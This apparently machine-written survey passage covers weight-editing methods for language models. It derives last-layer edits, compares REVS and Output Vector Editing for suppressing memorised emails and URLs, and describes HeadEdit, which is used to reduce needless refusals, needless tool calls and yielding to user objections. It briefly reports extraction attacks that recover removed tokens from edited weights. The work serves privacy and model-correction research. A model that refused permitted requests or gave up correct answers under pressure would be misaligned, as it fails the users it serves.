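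The previous section showed that Σ⁻¹a is V times the difference between the pseudoinverse targets, if the targets come from the centred matrix. MINT and the linear solve in STAR therefore use the best output direction for a last-layer edit, apart from the centring, but they don't include C.

| Method | Vector added to the output | Vector multiplied by the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete last-layer edit | Σ⁻¹(u_t − u_b) | C⁻¹k |
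| One gradient step | u_t − Σ_j p_j u_j | k |
| MINT | s_t − s_b, less part of w_i | a single neuron's entry |
| STAR, linear solve | s_t − s_b | k |
| STAR, Algorithm 1 | sizes from s_t − s_b, signs from the gradient | k |
| ROME | v* − Wk, found by search | C⁻¹k |

The derivation also suggests which neuron MINT should choose. If only column i of W may change, the least possible disturbance is m² C_ii / (k_i² aᵀΣ⁻¹a), where C_ii is the neuron's mean squared activation on ordinary text. The best neuron therefore has the largest k_i²/C_ii, so it is the most active relative to its usual level. In the worked edit, k is (1, 1) and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Changing only the second neuron causes 25% more disturbance than the complete edit, and changing only the first causes five times as much. MINT's scores omit C_ii. A MINT variant that ranked neurons by activation alone had worse specificity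 on all three models, and Gu and colleagues suspect that it picked neurons serving common functions such as code syntax.

For the worked edit, the complete formula gives the same update as ROME. Σ makes a difference when the tokens differ in both coordinates. Suppose the value is (1, 1), which gives logits of 4, 2, −2 and −4, and token 4 should overtake token 1. Token 4 trails by 8, so a lead of 2 requires m = 10. Moving along Σ⁻¹a changes the logits by −5, 0, 0 and 5, which leaves tokens 2 and 3 alone. Moving along a changes tokens 1 and 4 by the same amounts, but also changes tokens 2 and 3 by −4 and 4. This raises the variance of the logit changes from 12.5 to 20.5.

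In this example, token 4 now has a higher logit than token 1, the model's original top prediction, but token 2 has the highest logit of all. MINT handles this by checking the prediction after each patch and patching again if a third token ranks first. The linear problem can include several rival tokens from the start, with a required margin for each, as long as the differences between their output vectors and u_t are linearly independent.

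*Mind the Gaps* (October 2026), a study on repairing code models with a closed formula, describes an error by the difference between the same two token output vectors and corrects it by changing neuron output vectors. It fits each patch to several phrasings of a prompt, because a patch fitted to one phrasing, and so to one key, depends on the activations that phrasing produces. Each phrasing adds a key, and so a condition, to the linear problem.

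### Raising the probability of an opening

An edit from October 2026 comes close to the complete formula and tests the part that MINT and STAR leave out. Wang and colleagues had found that the base version of Olmo-3-7B, before any reinforcement learning, solved 42% of MATH-500 problems. When they started its answer with two tokens, a full stop with a blank line and then "Okay", it solved 78%. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%, and the training had raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. They wanted to know whether changing one matrix could make the base model produce the opening by itself.

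Wang and colleagues use the gradient G of the opening's log probability with respect to W in the last layer, averaged over prompts. To first order, an edit raises the log probability by the sum of the products of corresponding entries in G and ΔW. They maximise this gain while limiting the average disturbance tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), which gives

ΔW ∝ G C⁻¹

For one prompt and one token t, ignoring normalisation, G is (u_t − Σ_j p_j u_j) kᵀ, so the edit is the outer product of u_t − Σ_j p_j u_j and C⁻¹k. The key factor, C⁻¹k, matches ROME and the complete formula. The output factor is the plain gradient because the constraint measures the change in the block's output, not in the logits. If it measured the change in the logits, the edit would be Σ⁻¹G C⁻¹, which equals the complete formula up to scale when the gradient has the form a kᵀ. Wang and colleagues did not test this version.

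They computed G from 10 training problems with a single backward pass and C from 32,000 tokens of training text. They then scaled the edit until the opening had an average probability of 0.95 on those prompts. Because the edit changes only the last layer, they could calculate this probability exactly from stored activations, without rerunning the model for each scale they tried. The edited Olmo and Qwen3-14B each came close to the accuracy the model reaches when its opening is supplied. For Qwen3-14B, supplying the opening "Alright," raises accuracy from 72 to 87%. Unlike the main scores for MINT and STAR, these accuracies come from problems that weren't used to compute the edit.

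The table shows perplexity (lower is better) on C4, a collection of ordinary web text. Both versions of the edit are designed to give the opening the same probability, so the difference in perplexity between them is due to C.

| Model | Before | Edit with C⁻¹ | Edit without C⁻¹ | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.890 | 12.895 | 13.054 | 12.943 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.651 | 10.651 | 10.803 | 10.660 |

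Perplexity rose by 1.3 to 1.4% without C⁻¹ and by at most 0.04% with it, which is less than after reinforcement learning. Damage on prompts whose keys resemble those of the mathematics problems, such as a question that calls for a one-word answer, might still not show up in an average over web text. The task is also easy for a last-layer edit, because the model already continued well after the opening and often ranked the opening's first token near the top. The edit only had to change which of a few likely tokens ranked first.

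## Editing neurons by their effect on the vocabulary: REVS, Output Vector Editing and HeadEdit, 2024 to 2026

The edit that made Olmo begin its answers with "Okay" raised a token's probability, whereas stopping a model from repeating memorised text requires lowering one. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word, including people's email addresses, and retraining a model without the offending passage takes a lot of compute. ROME doesn't suit this task because the text may have no clear subject and there is no new answer to insert. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) compares several methods, including MEMIT, for editing out memorised emails, phone numbers and URLs.

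REVS and Output Vector Editing start from the token lists described in the third section, where U w_i is the amount neuron i adds to each token's logit. They change one entry in a neuron's list and look for the output vector w_i that comes closest to producing the new list.

### REVS

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, edit a neuron i that promotes an unwanted token t in four steps:

1. Compute the list U w_i.
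2. Replace the entry for t with a low number l, initially −10.
3. Multiply the changed list by U⁺ to get a new output vector.
4. Find the rank of t in the new vector's own list. If t still ranks too high, multiply l by 1.3. If it ranks too low, multiply l by 0.8. Then repeat from step 1 until the rank is close enough to the target.

The repetition is needed because U has no inverse, and going back through U⁺ introduces an error. The realised fraction c_t from the fifth section gives the size of that error. If the columns of U are linearly independent and we ignore the final normalisation, one pass gives

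w_i′ = w_i + (l − u_t · w_i) s_t

so the entry for t moves only a fraction c_t of the way to l. Every pass also moves w_i along the same direction, s_t. The loop is therefore a search for one number, the distance to move along s_t. (The paper doesn't include this derivation.)

In the four-token model, a neuron with output vector (1, −1) has the list 2, 4, −4, −2. Suppose token 2 is unwanted. Setting its entry to −10 would require a change of −14, but since c_t is 1/2, the entry falls by only 7, to −3. The new list is 2, −3, 3, −2. Token 2 now ranks last, but token 3, whose output vector points opposite to token 2's, has risen from −4 to 3.

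REVS edits the layers in which t ranks high in the list for the whole feed-forward output. In each of these layers, it selects the most active neurons (the top 1,000 in Llama-3-8B) and edits them one by one, starting with those that promote t most, until t has dropped far enough in the layer's list. It edits at most 45 neurons per layer for emails and 130 for social security numbers. An attacker needs the whole sequence, so REVS suppresses only the two rarest tokens in it, which are "wis" and "avid" for "lewis.david@email.com".

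### How well REVS removes sensitive text

Ashuach and colleagues looked for real memorised data in 15,000 sentences from the Pile, a public training corpus. Llama-3-8B reproduced 205 email addresses and 203 URLs exactly, and GPT-J reproduced 288 email addresses. They also fine-tuned both models on 200 sentences containing invented social security numbers. They tested each method on removing 50 emails, 50 URLs or half of the social security sentences at once.

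Efficacy is a target token's rank among the model's predictions divided by 100, capped at 1. The score uses whichever of the two target tokens ranks lower. Specificity is the share of the other memorised sequences that the model can still reproduce. The table gives both as percentages for REVS and three of the six baselines on Llama-3-8B. MEMIT here lowers the probability of the target instead of raising it, and NPO-KL is a training method based on negative preferences.

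| Method | Numbers: efficacy | Specificity | Emails: efficacy | Specificity | URLs: efficacy | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVS | 98.9 | 82.2 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 78.2 | 30.9 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 63.9 | 24.3 | 53.0 | 49.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 |
| MEMIT, reversed | 30.7 | 22.7 | 63.6 | 24.8 | 34.4 | 12.0 |
| NPO-KL | 38.8 | 6.3 | 24.3 | 51.0 | 11.0 | 50.9 |

REVS had the best harmonic mean of the scores on all three datasets, but its results were much weaker on real data than on the invented numbers. After it removed 50 URLs, the model could reproduce only 31% of the URLs it was supposed to keep. General knowledge, measured by the MMLU benchmark, stayed within half a point, but accuracy on the GSM8K math problems fell from 47.8% to 44.2% after REVS removed the invented numbers. Its lead was small on GPT-J, where it had a combined score of 80.7 for emails and Head-Projection,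 another editing method, had 78.8.

They also tested whether someone with the weights could find the removed tokens by applying the logit lens to every layer. The attack takes the 100 lowest-ranked tokens as well as the 100 highest, because a token at the very bottom also stands out. In Llama-3-8B, REVS targets a rank of about 105,000 out of 128,256 in each edited neuron's list, which avoids both ends. Across this and two similar attacks, REVS resisted best on numbers and URLs and was a close second on emails.

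Setting the selected neurons to zero is simpler but worked badly, never scoring above 14.3 on GPT-J's emails. The paper lists 83.5 for REVS beside it, but that row matches the extraction test results, so the right comparison is probably 80.7, from the main experiment.

### Output Vector Editing

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, replace the search with a single calculation. Their method, OVE, starts from a prefix that prompts the model to repeat a known 20-token continuation. It picks a position in the continuation and makes the correct next token there, t, less likely.

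To choose layers, OVE divides t's entry in the list for the feed-forward output v_ℓ by the largest entry in that list:

(u_t · v_ℓ) / max_j (u_j · v_ℓ)

It keeps up to five layers with a ratio above 0.2. Within each layer, it selects the five neurons whose contributions k_i w_i are closest to the hidden state after the block, measured by the sum of absolute differences. It then keeps only the neurons for which t's entry in U w_i is among the 50 highest or 50 lowest, which leaves at most 25 neurons.

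For each of them, OVE asks for a new value q_i of the entry u_t · w_i:

q_i = −β sign(k_i) |u_t · w_i|

The request strength β is 20. A neuron that was adding 1 to the logit of t is asked to subtract 20 instead, and the sign of k_i makes this work for negative activations too. With δ_i = q_i − u_t · w_i as the requested change, the least-squares fit over the whole vocabulary is

Δw_i = δ_i s_t

REVS searches along this direction, and a rule sets the distance. The pseudoinverse target comes from the centred output matrix, so the fit ignores shifts common to all tokens.

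### When a contribution changes sign

The edit delivers only the fraction c_t of δ_i. If the neuron's original contribution to the logit was positive, its new contribution is the old one multiplied by

1 − (1 + β) c_t

With β = 20, this is negative only if c_t is greater than 1/21, or about 0.048. If c_t is 0.03, the neuron still adds 37% of what it added before, even though the edit's target was −2,000%. If c_t is 0.2, the neuron subtracts 3.2 times what it used to add.

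The average c_t is d/V, so the effect of β = 20 depends on the model. In OLMo-7B, the main test model, d/V is 0.081, and a token with this value gets a factor of −0.71. In Llama-3-8B, d/V is 0.032, so an average token would keep a third of its support. (These averages are not in the paper.)

Dividing the request by c_t would make the entry for t change by exactly δ_i, but it would also lengthen the whole update by the factor 1/c_t. The change for any other token j would grow from δ_i (u_j · s_t) to δ_i (u_j · s_t)/c_t. If c_t is 0.03, every side effect becomes 33 times as large. In the REVS example, dividing by c_t = 1/2 would bring token 2 down to the requested −10 but raise token 3 from −4 to 10.

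For a request of 1, the squared changes to the other tokens sum to c_t − c_t², as shown in the fifth section. After the division by c_t, they sum to 1/c_t − 1. The square root of this sum gives the overall size of the side effects, which is 5.7 times the wanted change if c_t is 0.03 and twice the wanted change if c_t is 0.2. These ratios are the same at any request strength, so a stronger request can't improve them, but choosing a token with a larger c_t can.

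### Choosing where to edit

Disrupting a 20-token continuation at one position may be enough, so there are several positions to choose from. At each position, the model has seen the prefix and all earlier tokens in the continuation. OVE excludes positions where the next token is a common function word, punctuation mark or single letter.

The multi-position version, OVE-MA, scores each remaining position by the predicted drop in t's logit, adding up the chosen neurons' direct effects, divided by the length of the weight change. For a single neuron this simplifies to

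|k_i| c_t / ‖s_t‖

The score therefore favours strongly active neurons, and tokens whose logits respond well to a small weight change. β cancels out, although the paper does not include this simplification. OVE-MA edits the best position first, rescores the unused positions on the edited model, and repeats until it has used its budget of output-vector updates. The budget is 5 in the main configuration and 20 in a stronger one.

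Hakimi and colleagues tested this choice by allowing up to five updates at a single position. Editing the first allowed position left 63.7% of the passages recoverable, editing the position with the best score left 50.0%, and editing the position with the rarest token left 80.8%.

Rare tokens are hard to edit through U⁺ because their realised fractions are low. Across 2,494 positions, rarity and c_t had a rank correlation of −0.84. For a centred U, c_t is small when u_t is close to the average token vector relative to the spread of the others. The vectors of rare tokens may stay near the average because training seldom has to distinguish them from other tokens. REVS deliberately selects rare tokens, which makes sense for hiding an address but makes the edit harder. Its loop increases the request until the token reaches the target rank, which also increases the side effects on other tokens.

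### Results on OLMo-7B

OLMo-7B's training data is public, so the passages could come from text the model was trained on. A first search of 10 million sentences used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier tokens at each step, and found 6,831 candidates. When the model had to generate the continuation from the prefix alone, only 634 candidates reached the required BLEU score, a measure of overlapping token sequences, of at least 0.75, and 336 of those were exact copies. The model did not closely reproduce the remaining candidates, more than 90% of the total, which had looked memorised only under teacher forcing.

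An edited passage counts as recoverable if any of 21 outputs reaches the same BLEU score. Greedy decoding produces one output, beam search (which keeps several partial continuations at once) produces five, and random sampling produces 15.

| Method | Still produced by greedy decoding | Recoverable in 21 outputs | Mean updates per passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OVE, one position | 41.01% | 63.56% | 2.81 |
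| OVE-MA, budget 5 | 14.51% | 24.45% | 4.99 |
| OVE-MA, budget 20 | 1.10% | 2.05% | 19.41 |
| REVS | 12.62% | 32.02% | 376.01 |

OVE-MA used about 1/75 as many updates as REVS and left fewer passages recoverable, although REVS was slightly better under greedy decoding. On 100 passages, increasing the number of outputs from 21 to 76 raised the recoverable share from 25% to 29% for OVE-MA with budget 5 and from 28% to 42% for REVS. These figures are lower limits, since more attempts could recover more passages.

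The number of updates is also a poor guide to the size of the edit. OVE-MA makes fewer but larger changes than REVS. After 100 passages were edited in sequence, the total weight change had a length of 13.8 for OVE-MA with budget 5, compared with 3.3 for REVS.

The choice of direction and the choice of neurons both matter. Zeroing the output vectors that OVE-MA selected left 71.9% of the passages recoverable, and applying the same suppression rule to random neurons in the same layers left all of them recoverable. More than 90% of OVE-MA's updates fell in the last 8 of the 32 layers, where directions computed from U are most reliable, and 44% fell in the last layer alone.

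The realised fraction, the share of the requested change that the edit delivered, predicted failures well. The next table groups the 585 passages edited by single-position OVE by their median realised fraction.

| Realised fraction | Passages | Recoverable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.05 | 28 | 100% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 106 | 86.8% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 195 | 63.1% |
| 0.20 or more | 256 | 43.4% |

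All 28 passages in the first group stayed recoverable, as expected from the 1/21 threshold. The groups also differ in their tokens, contexts and selected neurons, so the table doesn't show that c_t alone caused the difference. A large c_t is not enough for success, because 43% of the passages in the last group were still recoverable.

The comparison should be read with caution because Hakimi and colleagues had used 240 of the 634 passages to develop OVE. They also ran REVS on one token, at the first allowed position, whereas the original method suppresses two rare tokens. Their REVS settings were those published for GPT-J. The result also doesn't show which part of OVE-MA gave it the advantage.

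### Damage to other contexts

Suppressing "de" in one memorised passage can stop the model from writing "de" elsewhere. After one such edit, OLMo-7B no longer continued "Quinn Emanuel and Mishcon" with "de", although it had previously given that token a probability close to 1. Hakimi and colleagues chose this example for its severity. To measure how common the problem was, they collected other contexts in which the original model correctly predicted one of the edited tokens. OVE-MA made 19.3% of these predictions wrong with a budget of 5 and 53.3% with a budget of 20, while REVS made 4.1% wrong.

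Like MINT's patches, these edits affect every input on which the neuron is active. OVE gives priority to neurons with a strong effect on t, and these are likely to be active wherever t is a good prediction. The method doesn't account for how active a neuron usually is, so it has nothing like ROME's factor C⁻¹, which limits the edit's effect on ordinary keys.

Despite this damage, average accuracy on three general benchmarks changed by less than 0.4 percentage points with budget 5. Most text doesn't need the few tokens that an edit suppresses, so an average over ordinary text can barely change even when the model has almost lost the ability to produce a particular word.

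### A hundred edits in a row

All these tests restored the original weights after each passage. To see how damage accumulates, Hakimi and colleagues applied the same 100 edits in three orders, without restoring the weights between edits. Perplexity on WikiText was 16.59 before the edits, and the table shows how much it had risen after all 100.

| Method | First order | Second order | Third order | Recoverable, average |
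| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OVE-MA, budget 5 | 1.5 | 107.7 | 49.5 | 3.7% |
| OVE-MA, budget 20 | 8.1 | 747.4 | 9.9 | 0.3% |
| REVS | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 26.0% |

After 50 edits, the average increase with budget 5 was only 1.3, so most of the damage came in the second half. This resembles the sudden collapse of ROME and MEMIT in long sequences. The low recovery rates are weaker evidence here than in the single-edit tests, because a model this badly damaged would fail to reproduce many passages anyway.

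The rule for setting the request may contribute to the problem, though the paper doesn't discuss this. The request is 20 times the neuron's *current* effect on t. If c_t is 0.2, the first edit changes an effect of 1 to −3.2. For a second edit of the same neuron and token, the request is −64 and the result is −15.4. A third edit would bring the effect to about −74. An edited neuron still passes the vocabulary filter, because t is now among its lowest entries. Any passages that share a token and a neuron could therefore make the weights grow quickly. REVS uses a target rank instead, so it doesn't need to push a neuron further once the token is low enough.

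### Results on three other models

REVS did better on the other models tested. The table gives the share of passages recoverable after separate edits, and then the share of correct predictions of the edited tokens elsewhere that became wrong.

| Model | OVE-MA, budget 5 | OVE-MA, budget 20 | REVS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-7B | 24.5 / 19.3 | 2.1 / 53.3 | 32.0 / 4.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 90.2 / 3.7 | 84.4 / 6.0 | 36.1 / 9.2 |
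| SmolLM-360M | 72.7 / 5.5 | 65.3 / 8.2 | 14.0 / 5.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 57.7 / 4.3 | 18.0 / 16.0 | 14.0 / 12.4 |

The 1/21 threshold may explain part of this. With vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, OLMo-1B (d = 2,048) and SmolLM-360M (d = 960) have average realised fractions of 0.041 and 0.020. Both are below the threshold, so β = 20 leaves an average token with some of its support. OVE-MA looks for better tokens, but it has fewer to choose from in these models. A larger β might help but would cause larger side effects, and Hakimi and colleagues did not tune β for each model. Llama2-7B doesn't fit this explanation, because its average is 0.128, the highest of the four models.

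REVS succeeded on Llama2-7B but did considerable damage to the rest of the model. Suppressing a single passage raised the average log loss on WikiText by 0.87, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.4, and lowered accuracy on a set of factual questions by 8.8 points. OVE-MA left both measures almost unchanged. With the GPT-J settings, REVS had to move a token to at least rank 30,000, which is close to the bottom of Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary. Settings scaled to the vocabulary left 21.3% of the passages recoverable but still raised the log loss by 0.56. Neither method was best at both suppressing passages and preserving the rest of the model.

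### HeadEdit: changing the last hidden state

The neuron edits change one layer's output and rely on that change reaching the logits intact. *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead acts directly on the last hidden state, just before the model multiplies it by U. It also has a different goal and is meant to correct habits such as refusing harmless requests, calling tools needlessly and giving up a correct answer when the user objects.

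HeadEdit needs pairs of completions for the same prompt, one good and one bad. The frozen model reads both, and the method summarises the last-layer hidden states of each completion as one vector. It takes the difference between the two vectors for every pair, subtracts the average difference, and uses the singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the differences vary most. The top r directions, with r at most 8, form the columns of a d-by-r matrix B. At inference, the last hidden state h becomes

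h′ = (I − α B Bᵀ) h

This rescales the part of h that lies in the directions of B and leaves everything orthogonal to them alone. Setting α to 1 removes that part, and larger values reverse it. Since the logits are U h′, we get the same result by keeping h and replacing the output matrix with

U′ = U − α (U B) Bᵀ

so HeadEdit amounts to a temporary change of U with rank at most r. In the four-token model, let B be the single direction (1, 0) and let α be 2. The state (0.5, 1) becomes (−0.5, 1), and its logits change from 2.5, 0.5, −0.5, −2.5 to −0.5, −2.5, 2.5, 0.5. The model now predicts token 3 instead of token 1. Reversing the sign of the first column of U gives the same logits.

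The correction adapts to the prompt because it depends on Bᵀh. But the labels "good" and "bad" play a smaller part than one might expect. If we swapped them in every pair, all the differences would change sign, and B would span the same directions as before. The pairs therefore identify *where* the two behaviours differ. The labels affect the edit only through the choice of r and α, which He and colleagues select by accuracy on separate development prompts. (This observation follows from the formula and isn't in the paper.)

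In the experiments, HeadEdit changed the hidden state only when the model generated the first token of its answer. That token then changed the rest of the answer, much as supplying "Okay" changed how Olmo solved mathematics problems.

### HeadEdit's results

The table shows accuracy on the three tasks. For tool use and refusals, accuracy counts both unneeded and missed tool calls or refusals, so a model can't score well by never calling a tool or never refusing. The third column gives the best result among four methods that steer hidden states or attention heads. LoRA-DPO trains low-rank weight changes on the same pairs.

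| Model and task | Unedited | Best other steering | HeadEdit | LoRA-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, tool use | 57.0 | 58.2 | 66.1 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, refusals | 60.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, yielding to the user | 37.8 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, tool use | 52.0 | 53.0 | 54.9 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, refusals | 65.7 | 70.6 | 70.3 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, yielding to the user | 25.3 | 26.5 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
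| Llama-3.2-3B, tool use | 63.2 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusals | 85.1 | 85.9 | 86.9 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, yielding to the user | 42.7 | 44.5 | 49.4 | 61.0 |

HeadEdit beat the unedited model in all nine cases and the other steering methods in seven. Some of those leads are small. The test of yielding to the user has at most 200 questions, so HeadEdit's 1.4-point lead on Qwen comes from two or three answers. Training beat HeadEdit in four cases, including all three tests of yielding to the user. Applying HeadEdit to the trained models without changing its settings raised accuracy in six cases and lowered it in three.

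The tool-use edit cut Qwen's rate of needless tool calls from 97.8% to 52.9%, but it also cut the share of necessary calls Qwen made from 99.7% to 80.9%. After the refusal edit, all three models still refused unsafe requests as often as before. The edits mostly preserved general ability, with one sizable exception. The edit against yielding to the user lowered Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.2 points, although it raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 3.8 points.

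He and colleagues argue that the models often represent the right decision without acting on it. A linear probe on the last hidden state of the prompt predicted whether Qwen needed a tool with an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The eight coordinates in Bᵀh alone gave 0.81, and eight random directions gave 0.71. Yet editing along random directions barely changed the model's behaviour, even when the logit changes were equally large. A direction can therefore help predict a property without being useful for changing it, as in the fifth section's distinction between probes and added vectors.

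Subtracting the average difference can also discard something useful. For Llama's tool use, the eight directions captured only 43% of the squared length of the average difference. Including the average as one of the directions raised accuracy from 65.6% to 66.8% and the share of necessary tool calls from 94.0% to 97.5%, both with α = 1. This variant produced the result in the table and was used only for that model and task.

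### What changes when the weights stay fixed

HeadEdit's edits are easy to undo because it doesn't change the weights. An operator can switch it off, use different settings for different tasks or limit it to one position. Even a hundred past requests leave the model unchanged. HeadEdit also adds little computation, and with U B stored in advance, generation was as fast as without the edit. An attacker has no weight difference to analyse, whereas Sun and colleagues recovered edited names from the weight differences produced by rank-one updates.

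An inference-time edit still needs a rule for when to apply it. Hakimi and colleagues tried to reduce memorisation by subtracting a fixed vector from OLMo-7B's hidden states at layer 25 throughout generation. This left 28.4% of the passages recoverable, close to OVE-MA's 24.5%. But the subtraction applied to every prompt, and on random text the KL divergence between predictions before and after the edit was 0.068, compared with 0.0004 for OVE-MA. A neuron edit is more selective because it has no effect where the neuron is inactive. HeadEdit avoids some of the damage caused by editing throughout generation because it acts only once per answer.

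Storing U′ in place of U would make HeadEdit permanent. The edit would then apply at every position, which the experiments didn't test, and in a model with tied matrices it would also change the input embeddings. The temporary version has to be applied by the software that runs the model. A company can do this to correct needless refusals in its own service, but it doesn't protect someone whose email address is in an openly released model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the edit.
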